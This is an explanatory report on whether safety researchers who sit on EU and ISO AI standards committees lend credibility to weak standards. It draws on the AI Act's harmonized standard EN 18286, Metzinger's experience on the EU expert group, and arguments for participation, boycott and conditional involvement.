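# Whether safety researchers' participation legitimizes weak AI standards

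## How AI standards are written and who takes part

An AI standard is a technical document that sets out how organizations should build, test, document or manage AI systems. Committees of experts write these standards under the rules of national, European and international standards bodies, and many of the experts work for companies that will later have to comply. This work has mattered more in the European Union since 2024, when the EU adopted the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that leaves much of its technical detail to standards.

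Suppose a standards body offers a safety researcher a seat on one of these committees. A safety researcher here is an expert, usually from a nonprofit, university or public institute, who joins to reduce harm from AI and not to represent a company that must comply. The current draft looks weak, because an AI provider could meet it without reducing the risk it is supposed to address. The other members will finish the draft whether or not the researcher joins. If the researcher does join, the text may improve, or it may stay much the same and look more trustworthy because a safety expert helped write it. Which outcome is more likely depends partly on who drafts the text, who votes on it, and how late it can still be changed.

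### What a formal standard is

A recognized standards body publishes a formal standard after committee drafting, outside comment and a vote. Following the standard is normally voluntary, whereas a law binds everyone in its scope and elected legislators answer for it. The European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman that, since 1985, EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The AI Act works the same way. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or law enforcement, to run a quality management system, and a standard, EN 18286, describes what the quality management system should contain.

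A code of practice is also voluntary, but it comes from outside the standards bodies. The EU has one for general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. A company can write and revise its own safety policy without following any outside procedure.

EN 18286 is a harmonized standard, a type that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited a harmonized standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers. The burden of disproving conformity then falls on public authorities, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

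European standards also replace national ones. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) requires national members to adopt an approved European standard unchanged and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. They also may not publish a new national standard that adds requirements within its scope. A weak European standard therefore blocks stricter national standards on the same subject, so individual countries cannot easily fix its flaws.

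### The committees and their members

Each country has a national standards body, such as AFNOR in France or DS in Denmark. These bodies are the members of CEN and CENELEC, the two European organizations that write most standards outside telecommunications, and they cast the formal votes. In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which writes the standards for the AI Act. DS runs the committee's secretariat. Working groups on subjects such as risk management, engineering and cybersecurity draft the standards.

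JTC 21's international counterpart is SC 42, the AI committee of the standards organizations ISO and IEC. According to CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21 adopts SC 42's texts where they fit European needs and writes its own where they do not. The planned standard on logging, which covers the records an AI system keeps of its own operation, is an ISO/IEC project. A researcher who cares about that text would do better to work on it internationally than to wait for it to reach JTC 21.

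Four EU-funded organizations represent interests that industry-heavy committees might neglect. ANEC represents consumers, ETUC workers, ECOS environmental interests and SBS small firms. They are called Annex III organizations, after the annex to the EU's 2012 regulation on standardization that provides for them. (The AI Act has an unrelated Annex III, which lists high-risk uses of AI.) They have no vote, but they can lead groups. SBS convenes the working group that wrote EN 18286, and ETUC leads a task group on widening participation. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, while ECOS, according to the European Commission, mostly monitors. The EU gives annual operating grants of about €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC, and gives SBS €1.65 million a year for specific activities. These grants cover all fields of standardization, not only AI.

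### One standard from request to citation

The rules give different people a voice and a vote at each step.

| Step | Who speaks or drafts | Who decides | Who has no vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission, after consulting the Annex III organizations | National standards bodies accept or refuse, through the boards of CEN and CENELEC | Annex III organizations |
| Working group | Experts from national bodies and from organizations with observer status | The convenor judges consensus, with the group's agreement | Commission officials, who advise but do not draft |
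| Joint committee | One delegation per country; observers may attend | The chair judges consensus; if it fails, national members can decide by majority | Chair, secretary, Annex III organizations, Commission |
| Public enquiry | Anyone in a member country may comment | National standards bodies vote | Everyone else |
| Formal vote | National bodies, which must justify a "no" | National standards bodies vote | Everyone else |
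| Assessment and citation | Commission staff | The Commission | Standards bodies |

EN 18286, the quality management standard, is the only standard to have completed the whole process for the AI Act. The Commission first requested standards in May 2023, covering ten aspects of high-risk AI. It set a deadline of April 2025, then extended it to August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed both. The Commission judged the existing international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall purpose differed from those of the AI Act. JTC 21 therefore had to write a new text.

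It did so in its working group on operational aspects. Working-group experts serve in a personal capacity, although they are supposed to know their country's position. This step gives a safety researcher the most direct access to the wording, because an expert from a consumer group and one from a large company work on the same draft and nobody casts a national vote. Commission officials attend to check the text against the law. In February 2025 about a dozen of them reviewed all the drafts in progress and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The officials can press such points, and the Commission can later refuse to cite a standard, but it cannot dictate technical content that satisfies the law.

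A draft leaves the committee when its chair finds consensus. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, using the same terms as the international vocabulary of standardization, defines consensus as "general agreement" that meets two conditions. There must be no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from "any important part of the concerned interests", and the process must involve "seeking to take into account the views of all parties concerned" and trying "to reconcile any conflicting arguments". Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), the entry in the IEC's online dictionary, adds that consensus need not imply unanimity. So one expert's objection does not by itself stop a draft. Much depends on whether the chair thinks that expert speaks for an important interest, and the definition includes no test for this.

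The draft of EN 18286 went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18286*. The enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, after the usual twelve weeks. During an enquiry, people can comment even if they belong to no standards body, and the committee must decide how to handle each comment. National standards bodies vote at the same time. If the draft wins the vote and the committee accepts no technical changes, the committee may skip the formal vote and publish. CEN therefore tells national bodies to vote "yes" only if they could accept the draft without the technical changes they propose.

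The formal vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence*. At that stage, the technical content is fixed except for exceptional repairs, and new comments are held for the next revision. Under CEN's rules, a standard needs 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. A few populous countries can therefore block a text that most members support. For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN's *Voting policy* also provides for a separate count of one class of members, made up mainly of the standards bodies of EU countries. If the two counts differ, that class's result prevails.

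The vote calculation excludes abstentions, and CEN expects a national body to abstain when its own experts cannot agree. A researcher who splits a national committee can therefore deny a weak draft one "yes" vote, but to get a "no" vote, the researcher has to persuade the rest of the committee.

CEN and CENELEC published the standard, EN 18286, in July 2026. The Commission chose to have its own staff, from its AI Office and research service, assess it against a checklist. They check, for instance, whether a text is consistent with EU law, whether it is clear enough to leave no arbitrary choices, and whether others can reproduce its tests. The Commission then cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. The citation came almost three and a half years after the first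 request. The European Parliament or a member state can still object formally, after which the Commission may keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### How safety researchers get in

Researchers join AI standards work mainly through their national standards body. They apply to join the national committee that follows JTC 21 or SC 42, and the national body may then appoint them to a working group or a delegation. One application often covers both European and international work. In Luxembourg, for example, ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) offers members of the national AI committee access to both.

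Representatives of SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management, attended JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 as part of their national delegations, according to the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness' *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Delegates can influence how their country votes, but in committee they have to present a national position that takes account of all the interests at home, including those of companies.

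Experts can also join through an organization with observer status. Malcolm Fisk, a professor of ageing at the University of Central Lancashire, takes part as an expert for ANEC. Other nonprofits at the Copenhagen meeting included the equality bodies' network Equinet, the children's rights group 5Rights and ForHumanity, which works on AI auditing. Experts who join this way can argue their organization's case without first getting a national committee's agreement, but they have no say in a national vote.

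Standards work is slow and costs money. The European Commission pays for some of it through StandICT.eu, a fellowship program that has given more than €7 million to more than 900 experts working on digital standards. The average of roughly €8,000 each is too little to replace a salary over several years of meetings. Researchers who cannot afford to attend the meetings can still comment during the public enquiry, but by then the structure of the text is largely settled.

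Outsiders struggle to find out who took part. JTC 21 keeps its list of members on an internal platform, and the European Commission told the Ombudsman that the list shows which national body appointed an expert but not the expert's employer. Standards bodies can still publicize a participant. When EN 18286 passed its vote, CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* noted that ANEC and its experts had contributed "from the beginning".

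### The AI Act standards in December 2026

The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated 21 October 2026) lists EN 18286 as the only harmonized standard published for the Act and the others as still in development. The unfinished standards are late, and they include those on risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and cybersecurity. These subjects bear more directly on whether a given system is safe than quality management, which EN 18286 covers. At the end of 2025, the drafters of the risk management standard were working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions, and the cybersecurity group was rewriting its draft after the Commission found that it did not meet the requirements for citation.

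The European Union has postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late standards as one reason for the delay. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A researcher who joins a standards committee now can still affect most of the standards that companies will rely on when the rules take effect.

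None of these texts deals directly with the most capable general-purpose models, which worry many safety researchers most. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. It points their providers to the code of practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

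## The case that participation lends credibility to weak texts

When a safety researcher joins a standards committee, the committee and its supporters can tell regulators, journalists and buyers that a safety expert took part. Some people worry that this legitimizes weak standards by leading more people to accept them as adequate, and that this harm outweighs the good done by the expert's advice.

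Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, has described the problem from the inside. Metzinger served on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published voluntary ethics guidelines in April 2019. The group was an advisory body and not a standards committee, but it too put a few independent experts among many industry members. Much of the argument is in what Metzinger and a colleague wrote about it:

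1. The text will be weak whoever attends, because industry has too many seats for a few independent experts to change the outcome. Metzinger (2019), in slides for a European Parliament panel, called the group's guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and found "no real normative substance" in their concrete recommendations.
2. Outsiders judge the text partly by who took part. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh, in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, an article of April 2020, concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".
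3. The added trust displaces stronger rules. In a passage quoted by Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Metzinger wrote that industry cultivates ethical debates "to prevent or at least delay effective regulation".
4. So a researcher who cannot change the text does harm by sitting on the committee.

Metzinger did not draw that conclusion for himself. He stayed in the group and called its guidelines the best in the world even while attacking them.

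### The EU expert group and its red lines

The group had 52 members. By Metzinger's count, 23 came from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society, and only four were philosophers. In *No red lines*, an article based on interviews with members, Klöver and Fanta also counted the lobbying associations and arrived at 26 industry representatives, half the group. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, which also had an employee in the group and a link to it through the trade association DigitalEurope.

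Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. They held several workshops, and their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed the group to drop the term "red lines".

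The group's December 2018 draft listed these uses as examples of "critical concerns". Microsoft, which had no seat of its own but belonged to DigitalEurope, welcomed the change in a public comment, according to *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*, a May 2019 *Wired* article reposted by the Michael Dukakis Institute. The final guidelines did not use the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable". Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organization BEUC in the group, told Klöver and Fanta that DigitalEurope's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, had made sure "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl, also a member of the group, declined to comment to them but told *Wired* that the group's work had been balanced and not tilted toward industry.

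At least one cut came from academics rather than industry. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, including the danger that AI systems might become intelligent enough to act independently or develop consciousness. Metzinger thought such outcomes very unlikely but did not want to ignore them. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics in the group, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. The group reduced it to a footnote recording that members disagreed. The section was the part of the draft closest to the concerns of many safety researchers, and its opponents were independent experts who disagreed with its substance. The threat's success also suggests that the group wanted to keep its academics.

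Metzinger made these criticisms before the guidelines came out. The slides of 19 March 2019 noted that no non-negotiable red lines remained. In April, after the launch, Metzinger called the result "a compromise of which I am not proud" in a newspaper op-ed, *Ethics washing made in Europe*. Metzinger is harsher in the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, calling the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and describing ethics debates as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy.

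The same op-ed called the guidelines "the best in the world on the subject". Metzinger's reasons were that the United States and China had nothing comparable, the legal grounding in European fundamental values was "excellent", and the first selection of abstract principles was "at least acceptable". But Metzinger thought the group had destroyed the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. Metzinger also saw the guidelines as a first step, to be followed by a second round of debate led by universities instead of companies. Klöver and Fanta, who were critical of the process, found the text "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier voluntary codes.

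Metzinger was comparing the guidelines with what other governments had produced. The legitimation argument depends on comparing them with the rules Europe would have adopted without them. Even if the guidelines were the best in the world, they could have delayed better rules.

By 2020 Metzinger had become more bitter. That February the Commission published its White Paper on AI, a plan for future legislation, without waiting for the group's final results. Members learned of it from the press. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a University of Vienna philosopher who also belonged to the group, responded with the "fig leaf" article. They complained that the Commission had ignored the experts' advice, including a proposal for 720 university chairs in AI ethics. But they praised the White Paper's plan to have AI technologies assessed before they reach the European market as its strongest proposal.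 In a 2021 interview with the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger still called the basic European idea "goldrichtig", or exactly right.

### Co-optation and three kinds of "washing"

The oldest idea behind the argument comes from the sociologist Philip Selznick. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), he studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted farming in a poor region of the American South. The agency had to win over powerful local interests, partly by bringing them in, which Selznick called co-optation. In the definition Betz (1964) quotes in *Philip Selznick*, an organization absorbs "new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure" to avert threats to its stability or existence.

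Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation. In informal co-optation, an organization shares real power with people strong enough to demand it. In formal co-optation, it shares the public appearance of power and responsibility for decisions, but keeps control. The Tennessee Valley Authority gave real power to established farm interests, which won concessions and altered the agency's original goals. *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, a later study of five years of performance data from 500 organizations, found a similar danger and concluded that outside partners can bias an organization's actions toward its more advantaged clients.

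Co-optation can therefore change an organization a great deal, provided the newcomers have power of their own. A company with staff in several national delegations has such power in a standards committee. An expert from a small nonprofit, with no vote and no large organization behind it, is more exposed to formal co-optation. A committee chair may sincerely want outside experts and still run a process in which they cannot change the result.

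The term "ethics washing" adds the claim that ethical debate displaces rules. In the 2019 slides, Metzinger defined it as organizing and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* had made a similar connection in 2018. Metzinger's definition requires a purpose but not necessarily a lie, because everyone in the debate may believe what they say while its sponsor uses it to delay regulation. Metzinger thought governments did this as well as companies.

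The reliance on motive is open to challenge. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), Christoph Lütge, head of a Facebook-funded AI ethics center in Munich, answered Metzinger that "what counts for ethics is the outcome", whatever a company's motives. Lütge had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point holds for standards. A weak standard that delays a better rule does the same damage whether or not anyone planned the delay.

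*Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), by Mona Sloane and colleagues, warns of "participation-washing" when developers involve users or affected communities in building machine-learning systems. Such involvement can look democratic while giving people little say, and it can take their time and knowledge without proper recognition or pay. The term covers harm to the participants themselves, which the other terms mostly leave out. Even well-meaning designers can run an exploitative process. The concern also applies to standards committees, where experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels.

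The most recent term, "safety-washing", spread in 2022 and 2023 among people worried about catastrophic risks from AI. They adapted it from "greenwashing", which means making a product look better for the environment than it is. Safety-washing means using safety language, activities or people to present a product, company or rule as safer than it is. For instance, a company might publicize its safety team while giving it little power. The use of people matters most for this report's question, because a respected researcher can create the false impression without making any false statement. Some uses of the term imply deliberate deception, but a company that believes its own claims can mislead the public just as well.

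Safety-washing is harder to prove than greenwashing because experts still disagree about which methods make advanced AI safe, while an inspector can measure a factory's emissions. A researcher who calls a standard safety-washing may only prefer a different approach from the one the committee chose. The charge is more convincing when the researcher names a risk that the standard is supposed to reduce and shows how a provider could comply without reducing it.

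### How far the premises hold for AI standards

The advocacy group Corporate Europe Observatory has investigated JTC 21, the committee that writes the AI Act's standards. *Bias baked in*, which the group published in early 2025, supports parts of the legitimation argument, but its own complaint is that industry dominates the committee. It does not claim that civil society's presence makes the texts more credible, or advise anyone to leave the committee.

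Its figures make it plausible that the texts will be weak whoever attends. The investigators identified 143 people who took part in JTC 21, mostly through LinkedIn. Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and only 13 from civil society. The sample is incomplete, since the European Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. But a headcount may understate the imbalance, because a multinational can join the national bodies of several countries. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager".

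The best objection is that a majority of seats does not decide every clause. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the working groups. JTC 21 members also disputed the international definition of risk, which would have let companies balance measures to protect people's rights against "opportunity and profit". An expert who sat on both JTC 21 and SC 42, the international AI committee, said that nobody had challenged this definition in SC 42 until it came up in JTC 21. JTC 21's members had the legal support of the AI Act, so the dispute is little evidence of what a researcher can achieve without such support. It does show that some weak wording survives only until someone contests it. A researcher therefore needs to know which parts of a draft are still open to change, and this cannot be learned from industry's overall share of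 the seats.

There is some direct evidence that institutions cite who took part when they defend a text or a process. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked about corporate dominance, the Commission conceded that industry was in the majority but replied that experts from civil society and other societal organizations were "clearly more numerous than for other safety regulations". CEN-CENELEC likewise mentioned the consumer organization ANEC's contribution when EN 18286 passed its vote. Both statements may be accurate, but they use attendance as an argument for the process without showing the public whether the committee accepted what those experts proposed.

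There are two reasons to doubt that a researcher's presence on a standards committee matters much to outsiders. Companies will follow a harmonized standard to obtain the presumption of conformity, whoever sat on the committee. Outsiders also rarely know who the members were. CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct even commits participants to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants".

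However, the secrecy only partly limits the credibility that participation lends. An official can say that civil society took part without naming anyone, while the confidentiality rules make it harder for a member to describe how the discussion went. Added credibility probably matters most to those who still have a decision to make, such as a member of the European Parliament considering an objection to a standard, or a government outside the EU deciding whether to copy it. Measuring how much trust a researcher's presence adds would require experiments.

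The expert group is one concrete piece of evidence for the claim that trust displaces stronger rules. The group was also supposed to recommend how the EU should regulate AI. According to Klöver and Fanta, it suspended that work in November 2018 because it feared the ethics guidelines would be late. So work on a voluntary text delayed work on binding rules, which suited companies that wanted more time.

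But the EU still passed the AI Act after the delay, and the Act bans social scoring, one of the uses on Metzinger and Bergmann's original list. The sequence of events alone doesn't show whether the guidelines slowed the legislation or helped prepare for it. It does rule out the simplest version of the argument, in which a weak voluntary text satisfies everyone and regulation never comes.

Harmonized standards displace other standards largely without needing added trust, because national bodies have to withdraw their conflicting standards whether or not a safety researcher took part. The researcher's name could still matter later, if lawmakers or the Commission consider whether a standard needs replacing and are reassured by who worked on it. Whether the name would help a company defend itself before a court or regulator is a separate legal question.

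Even if all three premises hold, that does not necessarily mean the researcher should refuse the seat. The harm depends on how the text's reputation would change without the researcher, and the committee may simply find another expert or point to the organizations that remain. A researcher's absence can also count against a process without improving it. DataEthics' *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation* lists six minimum criteria for taking an ethics initiative seriously. The first is early and regular participation by outsiders, and the others include independent oversight and openness about why decisions were taken. A committee without outside experts therefore fails the test, but including them meets only one of the six criteria.

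The conclusion also rests on the assumption that a member lends credibility and takes none away. Metzinger's seat let him criticize the guidelines publicly and in detail. As Klöver and Fanta observed, only people who had watched the drafting could see the gaps and small changes of wording in the guidelines. The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler then cited Metzinger's experience in *Nature*, in an article warning about industry's influence over AI rules. A researcher who cannot change the text and keeps quiet about it fits the legitimation argument much better than Metzinger does. Even so, anyone defending the guidelines could quote their best-known critic calling them the best in the world.

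## The case that staying away leaves the drafting to industry

People who urge safety researchers to join standards committees argue that if researchers refuse, the remaining members will write the standard anyway and companies will use it. A researcher who stays away avoids lending credibility to a weak standard but also gives up any chance of strengthening it.

### How a draft proceeds without an absent expert

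Committees tend to build on whatever usable text is available. In 2024, JTC 21's working group on operational aspects was preparing a catalogue of AI risks, with the harm each might cause and possible countermeasures. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), the group drew on PLOT4ai, an online library of threats designed by the privacy engineer Isabel Barberá. It also planned to borrow from ISO standards, such as those on risk management for medical devices. Koen Holtman, an expert from the Netherlands, wrote a style guide to help newcomers contribute entries. People who supply good entries at this stage set the wording that others have to argue about, and anyone who comments two years later has to persuade the group to reopen it.

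Staying away does not count as an objection either. An absent expert cannot mount the sustained opposition that might stop a chair from declaring consensus. The standards body can still call its process open, because the expert could have applied to join or commented at the public enquiry. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) defended JTC 21 along these lines. It pointed to its grants for underrepresented groups and called industry's majority a "functional feature" of standards. Officials who consider that majority normal are unlikely to see an expert's absence as a protest.

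The members who remain also have more time. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. One said that Big Tech pays some people generously to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Interviewees also said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent. Leaving the drafting to industry therefore mostly means leaving it to established technology companies that employ standards specialists.

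### What supporters of participation expected

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon 2019), a report for the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, made the most detailed early case for joining. SC 42 was just starting, and Cihon expected its work to make AI development more efficient whether or not anyone intervened. Companies need little encouragement to write some kinds of standard. Phone manufacturers, for example, gain by agreeing on a protocol because a phone is more useful if it can call other makes. Safety standards are more like pollution standards, because each company bears the cost of complying while much of the benefit goes to others. Companies therefore have a reason to hold back unless regulators, customers or the public push them. Cihon concluded that a standard for safety in basic AI research was unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by the AI community. If he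 is right, the main consequence of staying away may be that nobody proposes such a standard.

Cihon thought even one researcher could have a large effect, because standards bodies expect technical arguments and let experts write the rules themselves. Cihon hoped for a standard checklist that AI labs would complete before starting research, recording what a system should do and how they had made it robust. Another proposal was a common way to measure what AI systems can do.

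Roberts and Ziosi give reasons to expect less from participation. Their interviewees said that members who don't know the procedures well are easily sidelined. Roberts and Ziosi also concluded that bodies such as ISO should standardize well-established practices and leave the newest technical problems to faster institutions. A researcher who worries mainly about the most advanced models might therefore join a committee and find that it is working on something else.

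Much of Cihon's advice was also for researchers at leading AI companies, few of which took part in standards work in 2019. That advice therefore supports bringing more safety expertise into committees, but is less relevant to whether independent experts can counterbalance the companies already there.

In their online guide *Standard Setting* (2023, updated by Holtman and Emborg in 2025), Pouget, Holtman and Emborg doubt that JTC 21 can produce numerical safety limits like those for lead in food, because AI systems vary too much and nobody has decades of experience with them. The standards will more likely describe processes that rely on expert judgment. A safety researcher on the committee might therefore do best to influence who makes those judgments and what evidence they need.

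The guide also explains that a working group may drop material that proves too controversial, even if the standard then covers less than the Commission requested. This may be better for safety than a weak compromise, which would give companies a presumption of conformity that they would otherwise lack on that subject. If the experts cannot agree on any way to verify that a certain kind of system is safe enough, the standard may offer that system no route to compliance. Its provider could still try to show by other means that the system meets the law, but without the presumption of conformity. Only members can withhold their agreement, which is a good reason to join even a committee that is unlikely to write a strong standard.

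*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues for government participation through AI safety institutes, which are state bodies that study and test advanced AI. According to the paper, the institutes would likely bring technical expertise, official credibility and the ability to convene experts in their own countries. They might also keep the focus on safety across several groups of countries working on standards. As of 2025, though, Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' relationships with standards bodies appeared weak.

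These supporters of participation agree with the critics that taking part lends a standard legitimacy. The paper on safety institutes says that people will trust standards only if a broad range of stakeholders helps to write them. Cihon likewise counted it as an advantage that when international experts engage, "this serves to legitimize the resulting standard". The supporters and critics disagree about whether the resulting standard would deserve that trust.

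### Why unions and consumer groups stay

ETUC, the European trade union confederation, takes part in some standards projects that it thinks should not exist. *Trade unions and the world of standardisation* (2024), a resolution of ETUC's executive committee, opposes new standards on matters that ETUC thinks belong in legislation or collective agreements. When such work goes ahead "despite our opposition", ETUC joins in and tries to stop the text from conflicting with existing law, international labour conventions or the role of unions, and then to make it "worker friendly". *Trade unions in standardisation-setting* (2025), from industriAll Europe, the federation of industrial unions, takes a similar position and holds that standards should cover technical issues and "never social ones".

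ETUC therefore expects less from participation than Cihon did. It would count a standard that does not interfere with collective bargaining as a success, even if the standard does little for safety. A safety researcher cannot use this reasoning unchanged, because a standard that does no harm to existing rules may still be weak.

ETUC believes in participation, but it is also selective and stays away from most committees. In its part of CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a presentation for committee officers, it described standards work as "pay to play". Companies can earn back what they spend, while unions need outside funding. ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff on standards and about 14 to 17 experts on technical committees, across all fields. It joins a project only if the work directly affects workers, it has the expertise, and it can afford to stay for several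 years.

ANEC, which represents consumers, wants standards based on consumer protection, safety and accessibility. According to its *Ongoing and past projects*, ANEC used a grant from the European AI & Society Fund to set up a task force of nine consumer experts. ANEC and BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) complained that civil society's views are not heard enough. Yet in CEN and CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, ANEC asks for changes that "strengthen, rather than overhaul" the standards system. ANEC and ETUC both receive EU grants for standards work and so have a financial interest in continuing, though both openly criticize the system.

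### What a seat is worth if the text stays weak

Supporters of participation often treat three benefits as one. A member may improve the text, learn early what is in it, or gain skills for later rounds. The last two benefits depend less on the quality of the final standard.

If the standard comes out weak, the member has at best kept it from being weaker. This may matter a great deal, since thousands of companies might follow the text. But almost any member can claim to have done this, and outsiders can rarely check the claim without seeing the earlier drafts. A later section examines the evidence on whether outside experts have changed standards.

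Early knowledge of a draft standard keeps much of its value even when the text is weak. Isabelle Schömann, then ETUC's confederal secretary, said in KAN's interview *The ETUC* that first-hand information lets unions spot in good time the projects that affect workers. A standard's title and scope do not always reveal these effects. ETUC's AI task force met on 13 June 2025 to review the drafts on risk management and quality management, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. The public enquiry on the quality management draft opened four and a half months later. Outsiders cannot easily follow the work in the meantime. One critic complained to the European Ombudsman that the public has no access to the agendas and minutes of JTC 21 and its working groups.

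However, Pouget and colleagues note that members may not reveal the contents of working drafts or the details of ongoing discussions. A researcher can prepare a critique in private and publish it soon after the enquiry opens, but cannot send a bad draft to a journalist beforehand. Membership therefore helps the researcher's own organization more than it helps other critics.

Of the benefits of participating, skill depends least on the quality of the text. Cihon listed four things that people need to influence a standards body: technical expertise, money, timely information and knowledge of how the institution works. Cihon thought AI researchers had the first two and could get the others by taking part. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in the process. At five hours a week, that is about 390 hours, which a safety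 researcher could have spent on research. Spending that time makes more sense for someone who will stay, because committees typically revise standards every five years and JTC 21 still has most of its AI Act standards to finish. But company experts gain experience too, so a researcher who sits through one bad round to prepare for the next may be no closer to matching them.

A researcher can get much of the early knowledge and skill from a national committee, without taking a prominent role. But these benefits do not cancel the harm that the legitimation argument describes. If a researcher's name helps a weak standard block a better rule for five years, the skills gained may not make up for it.

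### Whether everyone could refuse together

The claim that the standard will go ahead anyway is usually true if one expert leaves, but it may not be true if many do. Suppose a committee has 20 independent experts, and outsiders will accept its process as balanced as long as at least five remain. The first 15 can leave with no effect, but the sixteenth departure would end that acceptance. While all 20 are there, each can truthfully say that leaving alone would achieve nothing, so they all stay.

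JTC 21 does stand to lose legitimacy from a joint refusal. In *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations*, its chair, Hallensleben (2025), told a conference that standardization has two "deliverables", the technical documents and an invisible consensus of "all relevant stakeholders" that gives the documents legitimacy. Hallensleben listed industry and civil society among the groups whose differences the committee has to reconcile. If civil society left, the committee could still deliver the documents, but it could hardly claim that consensus.

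The Commission might also find a full boycott awkward. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, the Commission's request for the AI Act standards says that fundamental rights expertise and other public interests must be represented, but most experts in the institute's research saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful civil society participation. The Commission has evidently tolerated limited participation, but it would have more trouble explaining a complete absence of civil society.

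A boycott would also leave the committee with fewer people to do the work. About a quarter of the JTC 21 participants whom Corporate Europe Observatory identified came from universities, think tanks and civil society. Pouget and colleagues mention the need for enough experts to finish on time as one reason to include more groups.

If safety researchers boycotted the drafting, the national standards bodies would still have their votes, and the chair would find consensus more easily without the people most likely to object. If the standards failed or stalled, the Commission could write "common specifications" itself under Article 41 of the AI Act, but as of July 2025 it had not publicly said it intended to. Delay could also hurt the people the boycott was meant to protect, because companies could use it to ask for another postponement of the rules on high-risk AI.

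The boycott would also have less force in SC 42, because ISO does not work under the Commission's request. ETUC has an automatic right to join standards committees in Europe but not at ISO. JTC 21 can adopt SC 42's texts, so some of the drafting might move to SC 42.

Organizing a joint refusal would be hard. Unions, consumer groups and safety researchers want different things from the standards, and the union confederation ETUC and the consumer group ANEC have chosen to stay. National standards bodies could invite other academics to replace those who left. Threatening to leave might take fewer people than a boycott, since two academics were enough to make the EU expert group cut its section on long-term risks. But that group's voluntary guidelines depended on their authors' reputation far more than a harmonized standard does.

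## The case for taking part only on conditions

A researcher can also agree to help write a standard but decide before the first meeting what would count as progress, what to say in public, and when to leave. Someone who takes this middle position can accept both that a researcher's name may lend credibility to a weak standard and that staying away does nothing to improve it.

A researcher who joins JTC 21's work on the risk management standard might define progress as a single clause requiring a provider to state how much risk it will accept and to hold back any system that exceeds that limit. "A stronger text" would be too vague a goal to check. It would be better to judge the result at the meeting where the committee decides whether to send the draft out for public enquiry, since waiting for the enquiry itself or for publication would be too late.

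Even under the confidentiality rules, the researcher can tell the national standards body at the start that a public critique will follow when the enquiry opens, and can ask officials not to present attendance as endorsement. (A later section covers the formal procedures for dissent.)

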